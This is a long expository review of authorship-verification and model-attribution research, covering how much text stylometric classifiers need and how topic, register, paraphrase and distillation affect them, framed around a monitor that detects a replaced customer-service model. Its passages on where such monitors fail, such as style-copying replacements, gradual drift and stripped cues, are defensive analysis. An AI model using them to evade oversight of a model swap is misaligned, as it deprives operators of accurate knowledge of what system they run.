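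Accuracy also depended heavily on the classifier and the topic. Luyckx and Daelemans mostly used a method that looks up the most similar fragments in memory. With 145 candidate authors and the same features, switching to a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between classes, raised accuracy from 11% to 24%. In another collection, in which eight students wrote on nine set topics, accuracy on fragments of about 100 words ranged from 28% to 90% depending on the topic.

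### Unmasking, for books and for shorter texts

The verification method that Koppel and Schler published in 2004, called unmasking, rests on the idea that two books by one author differ in only a few superficial features. Bevendorff, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing Unmasking for Short Texts*, describe how it works:

1. Cut both texts into chunks of at least 500 words.
2. Train a classifier to tell the chunks of one text from those of the other, using the 250 most frequent words.
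3. Remove the few words that help the classifier most.
4. Train it again, and repeat until no words are left.

As the words that best distinguish two texts are removed, a classifier's accuracy at telling the texts apart tends to fall quickly if the same person wrote both, because only a few words distinguished them. Accuracy falls more slowly if different people wrote them, because many other differences remain. A second classifier learns to recognise these two patterns. Koppel and Schler tested this method on 21 books by ten authors and were right more than 95% of the time. Each book had at least 500 kilobytes of text, or nearly 90,000 words.

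A text of 4,000 words yields only eight chunks of 500 words, which is too few for a useful curve. Bevendorff and colleagues therefore made 30 chunks of 700 words by drawing words at random from the text and starting again whenever they had used all of them, so each word appears about five times. Reusing words gives smoother curves, especially after averaging over several runs, but it adds no new evidence about the author.

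The shortened method was tested on 80 pairs of texts, half of them by the same author. When it had to classify every pair, it identified 59% of the same-author pairs, and 83% of its same-author labels were correct. It performed about as well as the best other methods for texts of this length, which were right 75% to 80% of the time.

The method can also leave a pair undecided when it lies too close to the boundary. When it decided only the clearest half of the cases, it found 39% of the same-author pairs, and all its same-author labels were correct. The test is too small to support Bevendorff and colleagues' view that results are almost certain at a still stricter setting, which leaves 86% of cases undecided. That 39% is about 16 of 40 same-author pairs, and 16 correct answers in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to 17%. At the stricter setting there were only about ten such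 answers.

### Chats cut to 250 characters

*Assessing the Applicability of Authorship Verification Methods* (Halvani, Winter and Graner, 2019) reports the measurement closest to the 40-word monitor. It compares 12 verification methods on sex offenders' chat messages from the website Perverted Justice. Each of the 660 test cases paired a questioned text with about 1,500 words of known writing, and in half of the cases the same person wrote both. The questioned texts averaged about 9,600 characters, or roughly 1,700 words. At that length, the best method gave 99% correct answers.

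Halvani and colleagues then took the six methods that had scored above 0.9 on the full texts and tested them with the questioned texts cut to 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 characters. They kept everything else the same, including the decision thresholds. The most stable method at 250 characters (a little over 40 words) was GLAD, which uses a support vector machine. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 73%.

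That 73% combines two very different error rates. On the full texts, GLAD wrongly rejected 4% of the texts that came from the known author and wrongly accepted 2% of those that did not. At 250 characters, it wrongly rejected 38% and wrongly accepted 16%. A monitor with those error rates would raise a false alarm on more than a third of the original model's replies. Some of the other methods did far worse because their thresholds no longer suited the scores. One of them labelled 653 of the 660 cases "same author".

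Even the 73% may be due in large part to vocabulary. Halvani and colleagues found many of the same chat abbreviations, smileys and obscene words in the shortest texts, and they suspected that the methods based their answers mainly on these.

Two more tests in the same study show that length alone is a poor guide to accuracy. In one, the questioned texts were excerpts of about 7,700 characters from scientific works, written on average almost 16 years before or after the known text by the same researcher. The best of the 12 methods was right in 79% of the cases. The other test used Reddit posts of about 7,000 characters, and the researchers made the topic misleading by pairing posts on different topics when the author was the same and posts on the same topic when the authors differed. The best method scored 53%, little better than guessing. Accuracy on texts of roughly 1,200 to 1,700 words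 thus ranged from 53% to 99%, though the test on scientific works had only 48 cases and the Reddit test only 60.

### Two benchmarks from 2026

More recent work uses neural networks and far larger collections. *GerAV* (Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) is a verification benchmark of more than 400,000 pairs of texts, built from German posts on Twitter and Reddit. In half of the pairs, both texts have the same author. Most tests compare one post with one other post, so the reference text is often as short as the questioned text. Tweets average 34 words and Reddit posts just under 70.

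The existing methods that Kiefer and colleagues tested improved from an F1 of about 0.78 at 25 words to almost 1.0 at 900 words. They also trained their own language models. The best of these, a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, averaged 0.83 across the test sets, compared with 0.74 for the best existing method, but it stopped improving at about 500 words and then got slightly worse. A version of the same model trained on longer texts did better from about 100 words onwards. A classifier therefore needs training examples of roughly the same length as the texts it will judge.

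Length alone does not explain the rise from 0.78 to almost 1.0. Tweets cannot be longer than about 75 words, so the longer texts all come from Reddit. The longest are each a collection of one user's posts, which covers more of that person's habits than a single post would. The estimates for long texts are also less certain because there are only 41 pairs between 777 and 931 words, compared with 3,604 between 25 and 30 words.

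Kiefer and colleagues tested such collections separately by joining all of a user's posts and splitting them into two parts averaging 326 words. Accuracy was about nine percentage points higher than in the other tests. Topic also mattered, with F1 on average 0.06 lower when the two posts came from different subject areas than when they came from the same one.

*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) covers ten languages and 428,150 documents, from social media posts to novels. More than half of the documents have at most 100 tokens, and fewer than 2% have more than 500. The researchers tested 47 neural models and three simpler methods, without training any of them on the benchmark, and found large differences between length groups. Each model did two tasks with the same texts.

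In the attribution task, the model receives a document and ranks 21,808 others by their similarity to it. Success@5 is the share of documents for which at least one of the top five results has the same author. The best model scored 0.258, compared with about 0.0002 for random guessing. In the verification task, the best equal error rate was 7.6%.

The number of candidates explains most of the difference between being right about 92% of the time in the verification task and finding the author only a quarter of the time in the other task. A model that wrongly accepts 7.6% of different-author pairs would accept about 1,650 wrong documents out of 21,808, and the right document has to rank above nearly all of them. The verification task was also easier than it sounds, because its different-author pairs appear to include pairs in different languages, which a model can tell apart without recognising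 style. Given the benchmark's mix of languages, a random pair would be in two different languages about 87% of the time.

### Why "5,000 words" and "0.78 at 25 words" are compatible

Eder's figure of 5,000 words is 200 times the 25 words at which GerAV reports an F1 of 0.78, but the two studies addressed different questions.

| | 5,000 words | F1 of 0.78 at 25 words |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Name the author of a novel | Decide whether two posts have the same author |
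| Alternatives | Many novelists | Two answers, each correct half of the time |
| Method | Delta, with the 200 most common words | Several methods, most of them neural networks |
| Standard | Accuracy no longer improves with more text | None, since 0.78 is simply the result at that length |

An F1 of 0.78 is also weaker than it sounds. If half the pairs are by the same author, a program that always answered "same author" would score 0.67. With the same split, and as many false matches as missed ones, an F1 of 0.78 means that 22% of the answers are wrong.

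The model from the section on candidates allows a direct comparison of the two tasks. A classifier that is wrong 22% of the time in each direction would pick the right author from 33 candidates, the number in Eder's 2017 English collection, about 32% of the time. In the 2015 study, Delta was right in fewer than 40% of cases with 1,000-word samples. Eder would count neither result as reliable attribution. There is still a difference between them, because the classifier had only 25 words of text and Delta had 1,000. Newer methods probably explain part of this difference, and online posts may also contain more obvious personal habits, such as unusual spelling, than edited novels do.

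F1 depends on class balance, which here is the share of pairs that have the same author. If only one pair in 100 had the same author, the same classifier would have an F1 of 0.07, because almost all of its "same author" answers would be wrong.

For the same task and method, higher reliability requires more text. Reducing both error rates from 22% to 1% takes three times the separation. Under the square-root law, that requires about nine times as much text, or roughly 230 words instead of 25.

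## Which features still work in a short text, and do they measure style?

A 50-word text is too short to estimate the rates of most features, but some features occur many times even in 50 words. Others are so peculiar to one writer that a single occurrence is strong evidence. Either kind can make a classifier accurate on short texts, but the classifier may be recognising the subject that the writer tends to discuss rather than a style.

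### What 50 words contain

The reply to Maria has 40 words, half of them function words, and 227 three-character sequences. The table scales these counts up to 50 words. Its figure for grammatical labels comes from an experiment in Gorman (2022), *Universal Dependencies and Author Attribution of Short Texts with Syntax Alone*.

| Features | Number in a 50-word English text | What they capture |
|---|---|---|
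| Function words | About 25 | Grammar and point of view, and to some extent genre and topic |
| The 1,000 most common words | At most 50 different ones, so at least 95% of the counts are zero | Function words and common content words |
| Three-character sequences | About 280 | Word endings, spelling, punctuation, and pieces of content words |
| Grammatical labels | About 835 | Parts of speech, tense, sentence structure |
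| Learned author embedding | Not countable, because the whole text becomes one list of numbers | Whatever distinguished the authors in training |
| Prompted language model | Not countable | Whatever the model attends to |

All the features in this table come from the same 50 words, so a larger number doesn't mean proportionally more evidence. For example, one use of "the" counts as one function word but also produces three or more character sequences and several grammatical labels.

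Function words are the traditional choice. Wang describes an experiment in which eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts. The rates of 60 function words were enough to tell which of two students wrote a text 81.5% of the time, and 50 function words with eight punctuation marks raised this to 88.1%. But those rates came from whole texts, and in a 50-word text most function words occur at most once.

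A longer word list does not solve this. On novels, Delta works best with 1,000 to 2,000 common words, but most of these are missing from any short text, and a longer list also includes more content words. In a study of forty newspaper columnists that Wang cites, the best results came from a list of words found in at least ten texts per author, which gave 90% accuracy with two candidate authors and 45% with forty. A lower threshold reduced accuracy because it let in content words, and a higher one left too few words. Adding punctuation raised accuracy with forty candidates to 61%.

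Character sequences were the most successful single family of features in the same study. They capture endings such as "-ing", spellings such as "organisation", and punctuation, without needing a word list. They also capture the topic of the text, since "refund" contributes "ref", "efu", "fun" and "und".

Gorman's grammatical labels are the features least affected by sparsity. A parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, labelled each word with its part of speech, number, tense and role in the sentence, and added the same information about the word it depends on. Gorman ignored the words themselves and kept only the labels, alone or in combinations of up to three, that applied to at least 5% of words. English had 191 of these. An average English word has 16.7 of them, so in a 50-word text each one occurs more than four times on average, and only 5% of them don't occur at all.

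With 20 authors to choose from, Gorman's classifier identified the right one 53.8% of the time from 50 words of English, 74.5% from 100 words and 98.3% from 500. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. In Polish, where words carry more grammatical information, the classifier was right 74.2% of the time from 50 words.

However, Gorman made these 50-word texts by drawing words at random from a whole novel, after the parser had analysed them in their original sentences. As in Eder's experiments, random drawing removes the clustering that makes real passages harder to classify. A real 50-word passage has perhaps three sentences, and all of them may be dialogue. Gorman also used only one novel per author, so the classifier may have recognised how a particular book is narrated. For example, in the German novel that stood out most, Arthur Achleitner used the present tense unusually often,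 which he may not have done elsewhere.

A learned author embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Training adjusts the network so that texts by the same author get similar lists and texts by different authors get dissimilar ones. Zhu and Jurgens (2021), in *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary*, trained such a network on Amazon reviews of at most 100 tokens. It correctly classified 82.9% of pairs as same-author or different-author, compared with 67.1% for GLAD, the method that held up best on short chats.

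Most of this signal came from word choice rather than word order. When Zhu and Jurgens shuffled the words of every review, F1 fell only from 0.83 to 0.78. Formatting helped too. In a comparison of smaller networks, accuracy was 73.1% with a tokenizer that preserves capitals, spacing and odd spellings, and 67% to 68% with four tokenizers that lose some of this information.

A prompted language model has no fixed set of features, so nobody can list what it counted or how often. Its accuracy can depend heavily on the instructions. Wang reports an experiment with blog posts by ten candidate authors, in which prompting GPT-4 Turbo to consider linguistic features raised F1 from 0.37 to 0.87. With 20 candidates, F1 fell to 0.63. In another test, on continuations of texts by people and by a GPT model, style embeddings were right 81.5% of the time and GPT-4o 67.7%. However, GPT-4o did better than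 the embeddings on fiction and academic writing, and current models are much stronger than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

### Why single tweets can identify their authors

Tweets make a good test because people write them as short texts. In *Authorship Attribution of Micro-Messages* (2013), Schwartz, Tsur and colleagues trained a classifier on character and word sequences, and on patterns of common words with gaps between them. They tested it on one tweet at a time, when tweets were limited to 140 characters, or about 25 words.

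With 50 candidate authors, the classifier identified the right one for 50.7% of tweets after training on 50 tweets per author, and for 71.2% after training on 1,000. Guessing would give 2%. When the classifier had a "don't know" option, it left many tweets unattributed, but more than 91% of the attributions it made were correct, at a recall of 60%.

One reason for this success is the amount of reference text, since 1,000 tweets of about 14 words each give about 14,000 words per author. Layton, Watters and Dazeley (2010), in *Authorship attribution for Twitter in 140 characters or less*, found little benefit beyond 120 tweets per user. That may have been a limit of their method, since Schwartz and colleagues' classifier scored about six points higher on the same data and kept improving up to 1,000 tweets per author on their own data. Accuracy also depended on the number of candidate authors.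 With 1,000 authors and 200 training tweets each, it was 30.3%, which is still about 300 times better than guessing.

Another reason is that many people have writing habits that nobody else in the group shares. One user wrote "yew" for "you", another ended remarks with ".. lal", and a third signed off with "smoochies,E3". Schwartz and colleagues studied 100 authors with 180 tweets each and found that 81 had at least one expression that appeared in 2% or more of their own tweets and in none of the others'. For 17 authors, the share was 10% or more. Five accounts, which were probably bots that posted news or auction listings, had an expression in at least half of their tweets.

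Signatures cannot explain all of the success, because more than four in five tweets contained none. It is also unclear how useful signatures are to a monitor. A customer-service agent may open every reply with the same greeting, but if the greeting comes from the company's prompt, a replacement model will probably use it too.

The Twitter users in this experiment may also have tweeted about different topics. Green and Sheppard (2013), in *Comparing Frequency- and Style-Based Features for Twitter Author Identification*, reduced such differences by choosing twelve users who all tweeted about finance. They compared word counts with 86 style markers, such as the use of capitals, punctuation and links. With two users, the word counts gave 76.7% accuracy on single tweets and the style markers 92.3%. With all twelve, the style markers gave 40.5%, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

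Consistency mattered more than length in these tweets. The classifier recognised the easiest author 66% of the time, although his tweets averaged 5.5 words, because he began almost every one by addressing another user. The hardest author averaged 15 words but varied his format, and the classifier recognised him 18% of the time. Green and Sheppard favoured authors with a fairly consistent style when selecting their sample, so their results may be better than they would be for a random group.

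*Forensic Authorship Analysis of Microblogging Texts Using N-Grams and Stylometric Features* (Belvisi, Muhammad and Alonso-Fernandez, 2020) reports much higher accuracy, 92% to 98.5% on tweets by 40 users, with the best result coming from misspellings and slang. But each test text combined 30% of a user's 120 to 200 tweets, so every decision used 36 to 60 tweets. In an earlier study of text messages by 20 authors, which the paper cites, accuracy fell from about 88% when the program judged 20 messages together to about 41% when it had only one.

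Tests on pieces cut from long texts can't replace these tweet results. A tweet is complete, while a 25-word piece of a novel may start mid-sentence and has no greeting or sign-off. Sentence lengths also vary much less in tweets, with a standard deviation of 6.4 words compared with 21.4 in general web text. People who write to a limit drop articles and abbreviate, often in their own way. A truncated text can therefore be harder or easier to attribute than a natural one of the same length. A company that wants to know how well its monitor works on 40-word replies has to test it on real replies of that length.

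### Recognising the author or the subject

People tend to write about the same things, so a program can often identify the author of a text from its topic. Researchers try to prevent this by testing on topics absent from the training data. But topics with different labels can overlap, and *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) argues that this overlap, called topic leakage, can inflate scores and make it unclear which model is best.

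Wang reports that a model using only content words reached an AUC of 0.95 on a benchmark that was supposed to be cross-topic, even on samples chosen to control for topic. This could mean that some topic leakage remained, or that content words reflect personal preferences, such as "terrific" rather than "great".

Results on Amazon reviews are ambiguous in the same way. Zhu and Jurgens trained one version of their network on content words alone and another on reviews with every content word hidden. F1 was 0.795 with only content words, 0.786 without them and 0.831 with the full text. A second network scored 0.735 with only content words and 0.775 without them. The scores without content words are good evidence of style, because the networks could use only function words, punctuation and the positions of the hidden words. The versions with only content words may have relied on personal word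 choice, the products being reviewed, or both.

In *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues (2020) made the subject matter a misleading clue to authorship. They used fan fiction, stories that fans set in existing fictional worlds, and tested each author on a world missing from that author's training texts. The accuracy of a simple classifier based on three-character sequences fell from 100% to 44.6%, and that of a support vector machine fell from 98.9% to 67.4%.

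This is close to a worst case, because the fictional world reliably indicated the author in training but was misleading in the test. The loss was less than four percentage points in an easier version, where a few training texts reversed the pairing of author and world and the researchers suppressed vocabulary specific to each world.

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, measured the effect in Reddit posts. They trained networks to decide whether two posts had the same author, and varied where the different-author pairs came from. The table gives the AUC.

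| Different-author pairs in training | Test pairs from anywhere | Test pairs from the same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| From anywhere | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| From the same conversation | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Much of the first network's AUC of 0.79 comes from the subject of the posts. In the test data, 55% of same-author pairs came from the same forum, compared with 2% of different-author pairs drawn from any forum. A program that used only the forum of each post would have an AUC of (1 + 0.55 − 0.02) / 2, or about 0.77.

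However, the network had learned somewhat more about style than the drop to 0.58 suggests. In that test, the two texts in every different-author pair came from the same conversation, but this was true of only 27% of same-author pairs. Pairs on a similar subject were therefore more likely to have different authors, so the network made mistakes when it treated a similar subject as a sign of the same author.

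The second network's AUC was about 0.7 on both tests, so it gives a better idea of how much style there is to find. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.79 corresponds to a separation of 1.14 and an AUC of 0.69 to a separation of 0.70. Under the square-root law, the second network would need about 2.6 times as much text to reach an AUC of 0.79 on pairs from the same conversation.

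Wegmann and colleagues sorted posts into seven groups by similarity, which partly showed what this network had learned. In one group, 97% of the posts had no final punctuation mark, compared with an average of 37% in the others. Another contained two thirds of the posts that used "i" for "I". In a third, 90% of the posts used curly apostrophes, compared with an average of 0% in the others. Such habits suit short texts because even a brief post has an ending. They help less with standard prose. The least distinctive Amazon review that Zhu and Jurgens found was in plain language with proper formatting, which also describes most customer-service replies.

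Punctuation also works better than most features when the subject changes. In one study in Wang's survey, researchers grouped three-character sequences by their position. When the training and test texts came from the same domain, sequences from the middle of words were among the best, at 61.0% accuracy, and sequences with a punctuation mark in the middle were the worst, at 12.4%. When the test texts were newspaper articles on a different topic from the training texts, the punctuation sequences were the best, at 46.1%. Testing on familiar subjects can therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong features.

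Removing names is another fairly safe measure. In a different cross-topic test on newspaper articles, hiding proper nouns raised the accuracy of a character-based model from 70.4% to 80.3%. Hiding all common nouns hardly changed accuracy on the articles, but lowered it by 14 points on film reviews from a single domain. Content words therefore helped on the reviews, but we can't tell from this test whether they helped as style or as subject.

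### Personal style or a choice of register

Even when the topic is controlled for, it is unclear what classifiers detect. The usual explanation of stylometry is that they detect idiolects, each person's own version of a language. Wang describes an objection by Grieve, who accepts that the methods work but argues that they detect small differences of register, the way people write in a particular situation, such as a news report or a complaint.

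Grieve compares two columnists from similar backgrounds at the same newspaper. One wrote mostly narrative, about past events and recurring people, and the other explained things in sentences with heavily modified nouns. Function words and a broader analysis of grammar both separated the two, in closely related ways. On Grieve's account, the function words differed because the columnists had chosen different ways of writing a column, which need different grammar.

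Other studies in the survey support this view. In an early analysis of common words, one writer's literary criticism was unlike his crime fiction, while crime fiction by different writers grouped together. For nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese, classifiers worked well within either form but did little better than guessing when trained on classical texts and tested on vernacular ones.

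Defenders of the idiolect point to differences between people in the same situation. Barlow compared six White House press secretaries, who shared a job and a register, and found that their habits remained recognisable for at least a year or two. In a later study, Barlow and Nini had 18 writers summarise the same text twice, thirty days apart. Every writer repeated at least one sequence of seven to nine characters that occurred in nobody else's summaries. With so many sequences, a few such repetitions might arise by chance. Barlow and Nini attributed individuality to the combination of many ordinary constructions, which would be hard to see in 50 words. Coulthard, who holds that every native speaker has an idiolect, wrote in 2004 that nobody had begun to work out how much data it would take to characterise one.

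Comparisons within one register cannot settle the dispute, because Grieve expects people in the same situation to choose slightly different registers. Following the same people from one situation to another is more informative. In one experiment, 21 American students each wrote about six topics in six genres. A classifier identified the right student 94% of the time when trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, and 82% of the time when trained on five genres and tested on the sixth. Guessing would give 5%. So something personal persisted across genres, but changing the genre reduced accuracy more than changing the topic did.

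A monitor that detects register instead of style could raise an alarm when a new prompt rule, such as Nubank's, asks for concise replies, even if the model hasn't changed.

### How far to suspect the subject

A classifier is more likely to rely on the subject when texts are short, because one topical word can outweigh everything else in them. Suppose "refund" occurs 20 times per 1,000 words in replies about refunds and 0.2 times in other replies. It then appears in 63% of 50-word replies about refunds and 1% of the others, so it is about 64 times as likely to appear in a reply about refunds. If one model uses a function word 30 times per 1,000 words and another uses it 20 times, the word appears in 78% of the first model's 50-word replies and 63% of the second's, a ratio of only 1.2.

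If the old model's stored replies come from a month with many refunds and the new model's do not, a classifier trained on both will learn to recognise refunds. It may seem very accurate until the topics change.

A high score on short texts is therefore weak evidence that a classifier recognises style, unless the test controlled for subject matter. A usable signal remained when content words were hidden in the reviews and when the posts came from shared conversations, but it was weaker. The Reddit results suggest allowing two to three times as much text for the same reliability. The company can remove most of the doubt about its customer-service monitor by having both models answer the same customer messages during testing.

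## How much output does it take to tell which model wrote it?

Researchers can easily have several models answer the same prompts, so a classifier can't rely on topic to tell them apart. They can also collect thousands of ordinary replies from each model, which gives passive identification, the kind that uses no special questions, plenty of reference text.

### Replies of 100 words, and of one

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 replies from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They further trained (fine-tuned) a text-embedding network on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the remaining 1,000 per model. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

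Much of the signal was in word choice. When the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the remaining words, accuracy was still 88.9%. Claude, for example, used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other models. A simple classifier that counted only words and pairs of words reached 85.5%.

The experiment closest to the customer-service monitor used four smaller models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, in the "instruct" versions that developers train to follow instructions. When Sun and colleagues told the models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. Guessing would give 25%. One short paragraph was still usually enough to identify the model, although the error rate nearly doubled.

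Sun and colleagues also cut full replies off after a fixed number of tokens. Accuracy rose with length and began to level off beyond 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. A single token gave about 50% accuracy for both the five chat models and the four instruct models. Luyckx and Daelemans needed about 140 words to reach a similar accuracy with five student authors.

### What an opening word reveals

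Every reply has a first word, so a classifier can use this feature even when the reply is too short to contain most other words. Chat models also tend to open with stock phrases. GPT-4o often began with "Certainly" or "Below is", while Claude often began with "According to the text" or "Based on the text".

Suppose one of five models opens 30% of its replies with "Certainly" and the other four each open 1% that way. A reply that opens with "Certainly" then has an 88% chance of coming from the first model, up from 20%.

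Later tokens reveal much less on average than the first. If tokens were independent and all as informative as the first, about a dozen would be enough for 97% accuracy, under the simple model of candidate scores that fitted the student essays. But in the experiment, accuracy kept rising for more than 200 tokens.

An opening is also easy to change. The company's prompt could prescribe a greeting, which a replacement model would copy. It could also forbid filler such as "Certainly", and a monitor that relied on that word would then raise a false alarm.

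### Fifty words from a longer reply

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested how much evidence remains when such cues are gone. They gave 799 prompts to one model from each of eight families, including Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1. For each test, they trained a simple classifier on the layout, grammar, wording and meaning of about 640 replies per model. They then altered the replies in several ways, including paraphrasing them with GPT-4o mini. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

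| Version of the replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.4% |
| Without the first and last words (15 at each end of most replies) | 76.1% |
| Also without formatting | 71.9% |
| Also without punctuation, symbols and capitals | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased in full | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, and without all of the above | 55.9% |

No single cue was decisive in a full reply. Even on the last version, which had new wording and none of the original layout, the classifier was more than four times as accurate as guessing.

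Accuracy was much lower on short excerpts. With 50 words of this last version, it was about 22% for excerpts from the beginning or middle of the reply and about 27% for excerpts from the end. It rose steadily with length, to about 50% for the full reply. That is below the 55.9% in the table, probably because the length experiment included only replies of at least 400 words. Excerpts from the beginning had no advantage here, which fits the view that stock openings are fragile evidence.

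Modarres and colleagues found that accuracy rose with length in the same way for unaltered replies, but was higher. The model of candidate scores allows a rough estimate of accuracy on 50 words of unaltered text. On the altered text, 50 words provided between a third and a half of the separation that the full reply did. If the same proportion holds for unaltered text, where accuracy on full replies was 81.4%, accuracy on 50 words would be between 30% and 45%.

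Sun and colleagues' classifier scored far higher, 93.0%, on replies of at most 100 words, but it had half as many candidates to choose from and, in their main setup, about 15 times as many training examples. Their short replies were also complete, with an opening and an ending, while the 50-word excerpts were cut from longer answers. A monitor reads complete replies, so its task is closer to theirs in this respect.

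### Close relatives

The models in these comparisons mostly came from different developers, and models from one family are harder to tell apart. The table shows how often a classifier correctly chose between two related sources after reading one full reply. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last row comes from Sun and colleagues, and the others come from Modarres and colleagues. The right-hand column estimates how many times as much text the classifier would need for 95% accuracy, assuming that its scores are normally distributed with equal spread and that the square-root law holds.

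| Sources | Accuracy | Text needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Two releases of Mistral Small | 94% | 1.1 times as much |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 3 times |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79% | 4 times |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 8 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 32 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B with two different sampling settings | 60% | 46 times |

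Accuracy for the six pairs of Llama models ranged from 61% to 72%. But a nominally close relationship between two models doesn't reliably predict how hard they are to tell apart. The classifier easily distinguished the two releases of Mistral Small, but was only 67% accurate on two releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash. An update may therefore change a model's style obviously or hardly at all.

Sampling settings determine how a model picks each token, for example whether it always takes the most probable one or draws at random. Sun and colleagues compared four sampling methods on one Llama model. Accuracy at telling two methods apart ranged from 50% to 60% across the six pairs, so a classifier that detects a change of model will probably miss most changes in sampling settings.

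Modarres and colleagues also created models that were even more alike. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems with LoRA, which trains a small correction to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then applied the correction at seven strengths, from 5% to 100%. The stronger the correction, the easier it was to tell the replies from those of the original model. Averaged over all strengths, accuracy was 58% to 60% for Llama and 68% to 70% for Qwen, depending on the features. Neighbouring strengths, such as 40% and 60%, were much harder to tell apart, with average accuracy of 51% to 53% for Llama and 55% to 57% for Qwen.

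A monitor should therefore compare new replies with a fixed reference from the original model. If it only compares each week's replies with the previous week's, it may miss a series of small changes that add up to a large one.

### Where the differences come from

Much of a model's style seems to come from its training data. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, identified which of six model families had produced a text 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They then trained three models of the same size on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the order of the data. They could still identify which model had produced a text, but only 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

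Fine-tuning can make models harder or easier to tell apart. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same dialogues generated by ChatGPT, and accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. When they fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on replies from Llama and another on replies from Gemma, a classifier distinguished the copies 98.9% of the time.

Developers do train models on the output of other companies' models, a practice called distillation. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, found errors consistent with this. They asked leading models to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models, without giving them examples or a list of candidates. The three best, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right developer for about 98%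 to 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the best result for eight other developers was 35%.

All three detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, and all three detectors noted the same dry wit in Kimi K3's texts as in Claude's. Claude Fable 5.2 had attributed 93% and 77% of the texts by Moonshot's two previous releases to Moonshot. But an attribution to Claude was not always a sign of distillation. In most of the texts by open-weight models that the detectors attributed to Claude, they noted few of Claude's typical traits, so they probably named Claude only because they did not recognise the real source.

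A classifier with examples from both models can often do better. Modarres and colleagues distinguished three distilled models from their larger teacher models 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time. But a monitor watching for an unknown replacement has no examples of the replacement's writing. If the replacement learned its style from the original, the monitor may detect nothing unusual.

### When the prompt fixes the wording

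Open-ended questions let a model choose its own words, but other tasks supply most of them. Modarres and colleagues compared five kinds of task, using 40 prompts for each, after training the classifier on other sets of prompts.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining four supplied notes into one text | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a supplied passage | 35.9% |

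When eight models rewrite the same passage, their replies share most of their content and much of their vocabulary. Each model's habits affect fewer of the words, so a reply of a given length contains less evidence of which model wrote it.

Some of that evidence remained. Modarres and colleagues represented each reply as an embedding and subtracted the average embedding of all eight replies to the same prompt, which removed much of what the replies had in common. This raised the accuracy of the embeddings from 30% to 49% on rewriting and from 26% to 53% on combining notes. A monitor can't do this in ordinary use because it would need every candidate model to reply to every customer message.

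Accuracy also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the note-combining task, the classifier recognised all 40 replies by Claude Haiku 4.5 but only six of the 40 by GPT-4.1. Claude may have had an unusually persistent style, or the classifier may have tended to answer "Claude" when it was unsure.

Customer service probably lies between these extremes. The agent chooses its own sentences, but the company's policy, the customer's records and the prompt determine much of what it can say. Accuracy on open-ended chat therefore probably overstates how well this monitor would perform. A week with many replies that only restate a policy would also provide less evidence than a week of open-ended advice.

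### Double spaces and cut-off answers

High accuracy on fairly short texts can also depend on quirks of one dataset. In *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, Przystalski and colleagues (2025) asked six models to describe 2,424 topics in ten sentences each, and added the openings of the Wikipedia articles on the same topics to the dataset. The models' texts averaged 144 to 249 words and punctuation marks, depending on the model.

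With seven possible sources, a classifier based on 196 ready-made measures of style was right about 76% of the time, and one based on the frequencies of 3,000 words and grammatical patterns was right about 89% of the time. Guessing would be right 14% of the time. The two classifiers' Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, were 0.72 and 0.87. With only two possible sources, accuracy ranged from 77% for Llama 2 and Orca to almost 100% for several other pairs.

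Some of the clues had little to do with style in the usual sense. Llama 2 left double spaces between words or a space at the start of a text, and this spacing was among the most useful features in the seven-way test. Przystalski and colleagues removed it from the frequency features for the two-way comparisons, and accuracy remained high. Three of the models also tended to stop after about seven sentences, although the prompt asked for ten.

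The method did not work well on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Przystalski and colleagues used a benchmark for distinguishing human from machine writing, training the method on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents and testing it on reviews and news. F1 was 0.48 with the ready-made measures and 0.54 with the frequencies, compared with 0.66 for a simple baseline and 0.81 for the best system.

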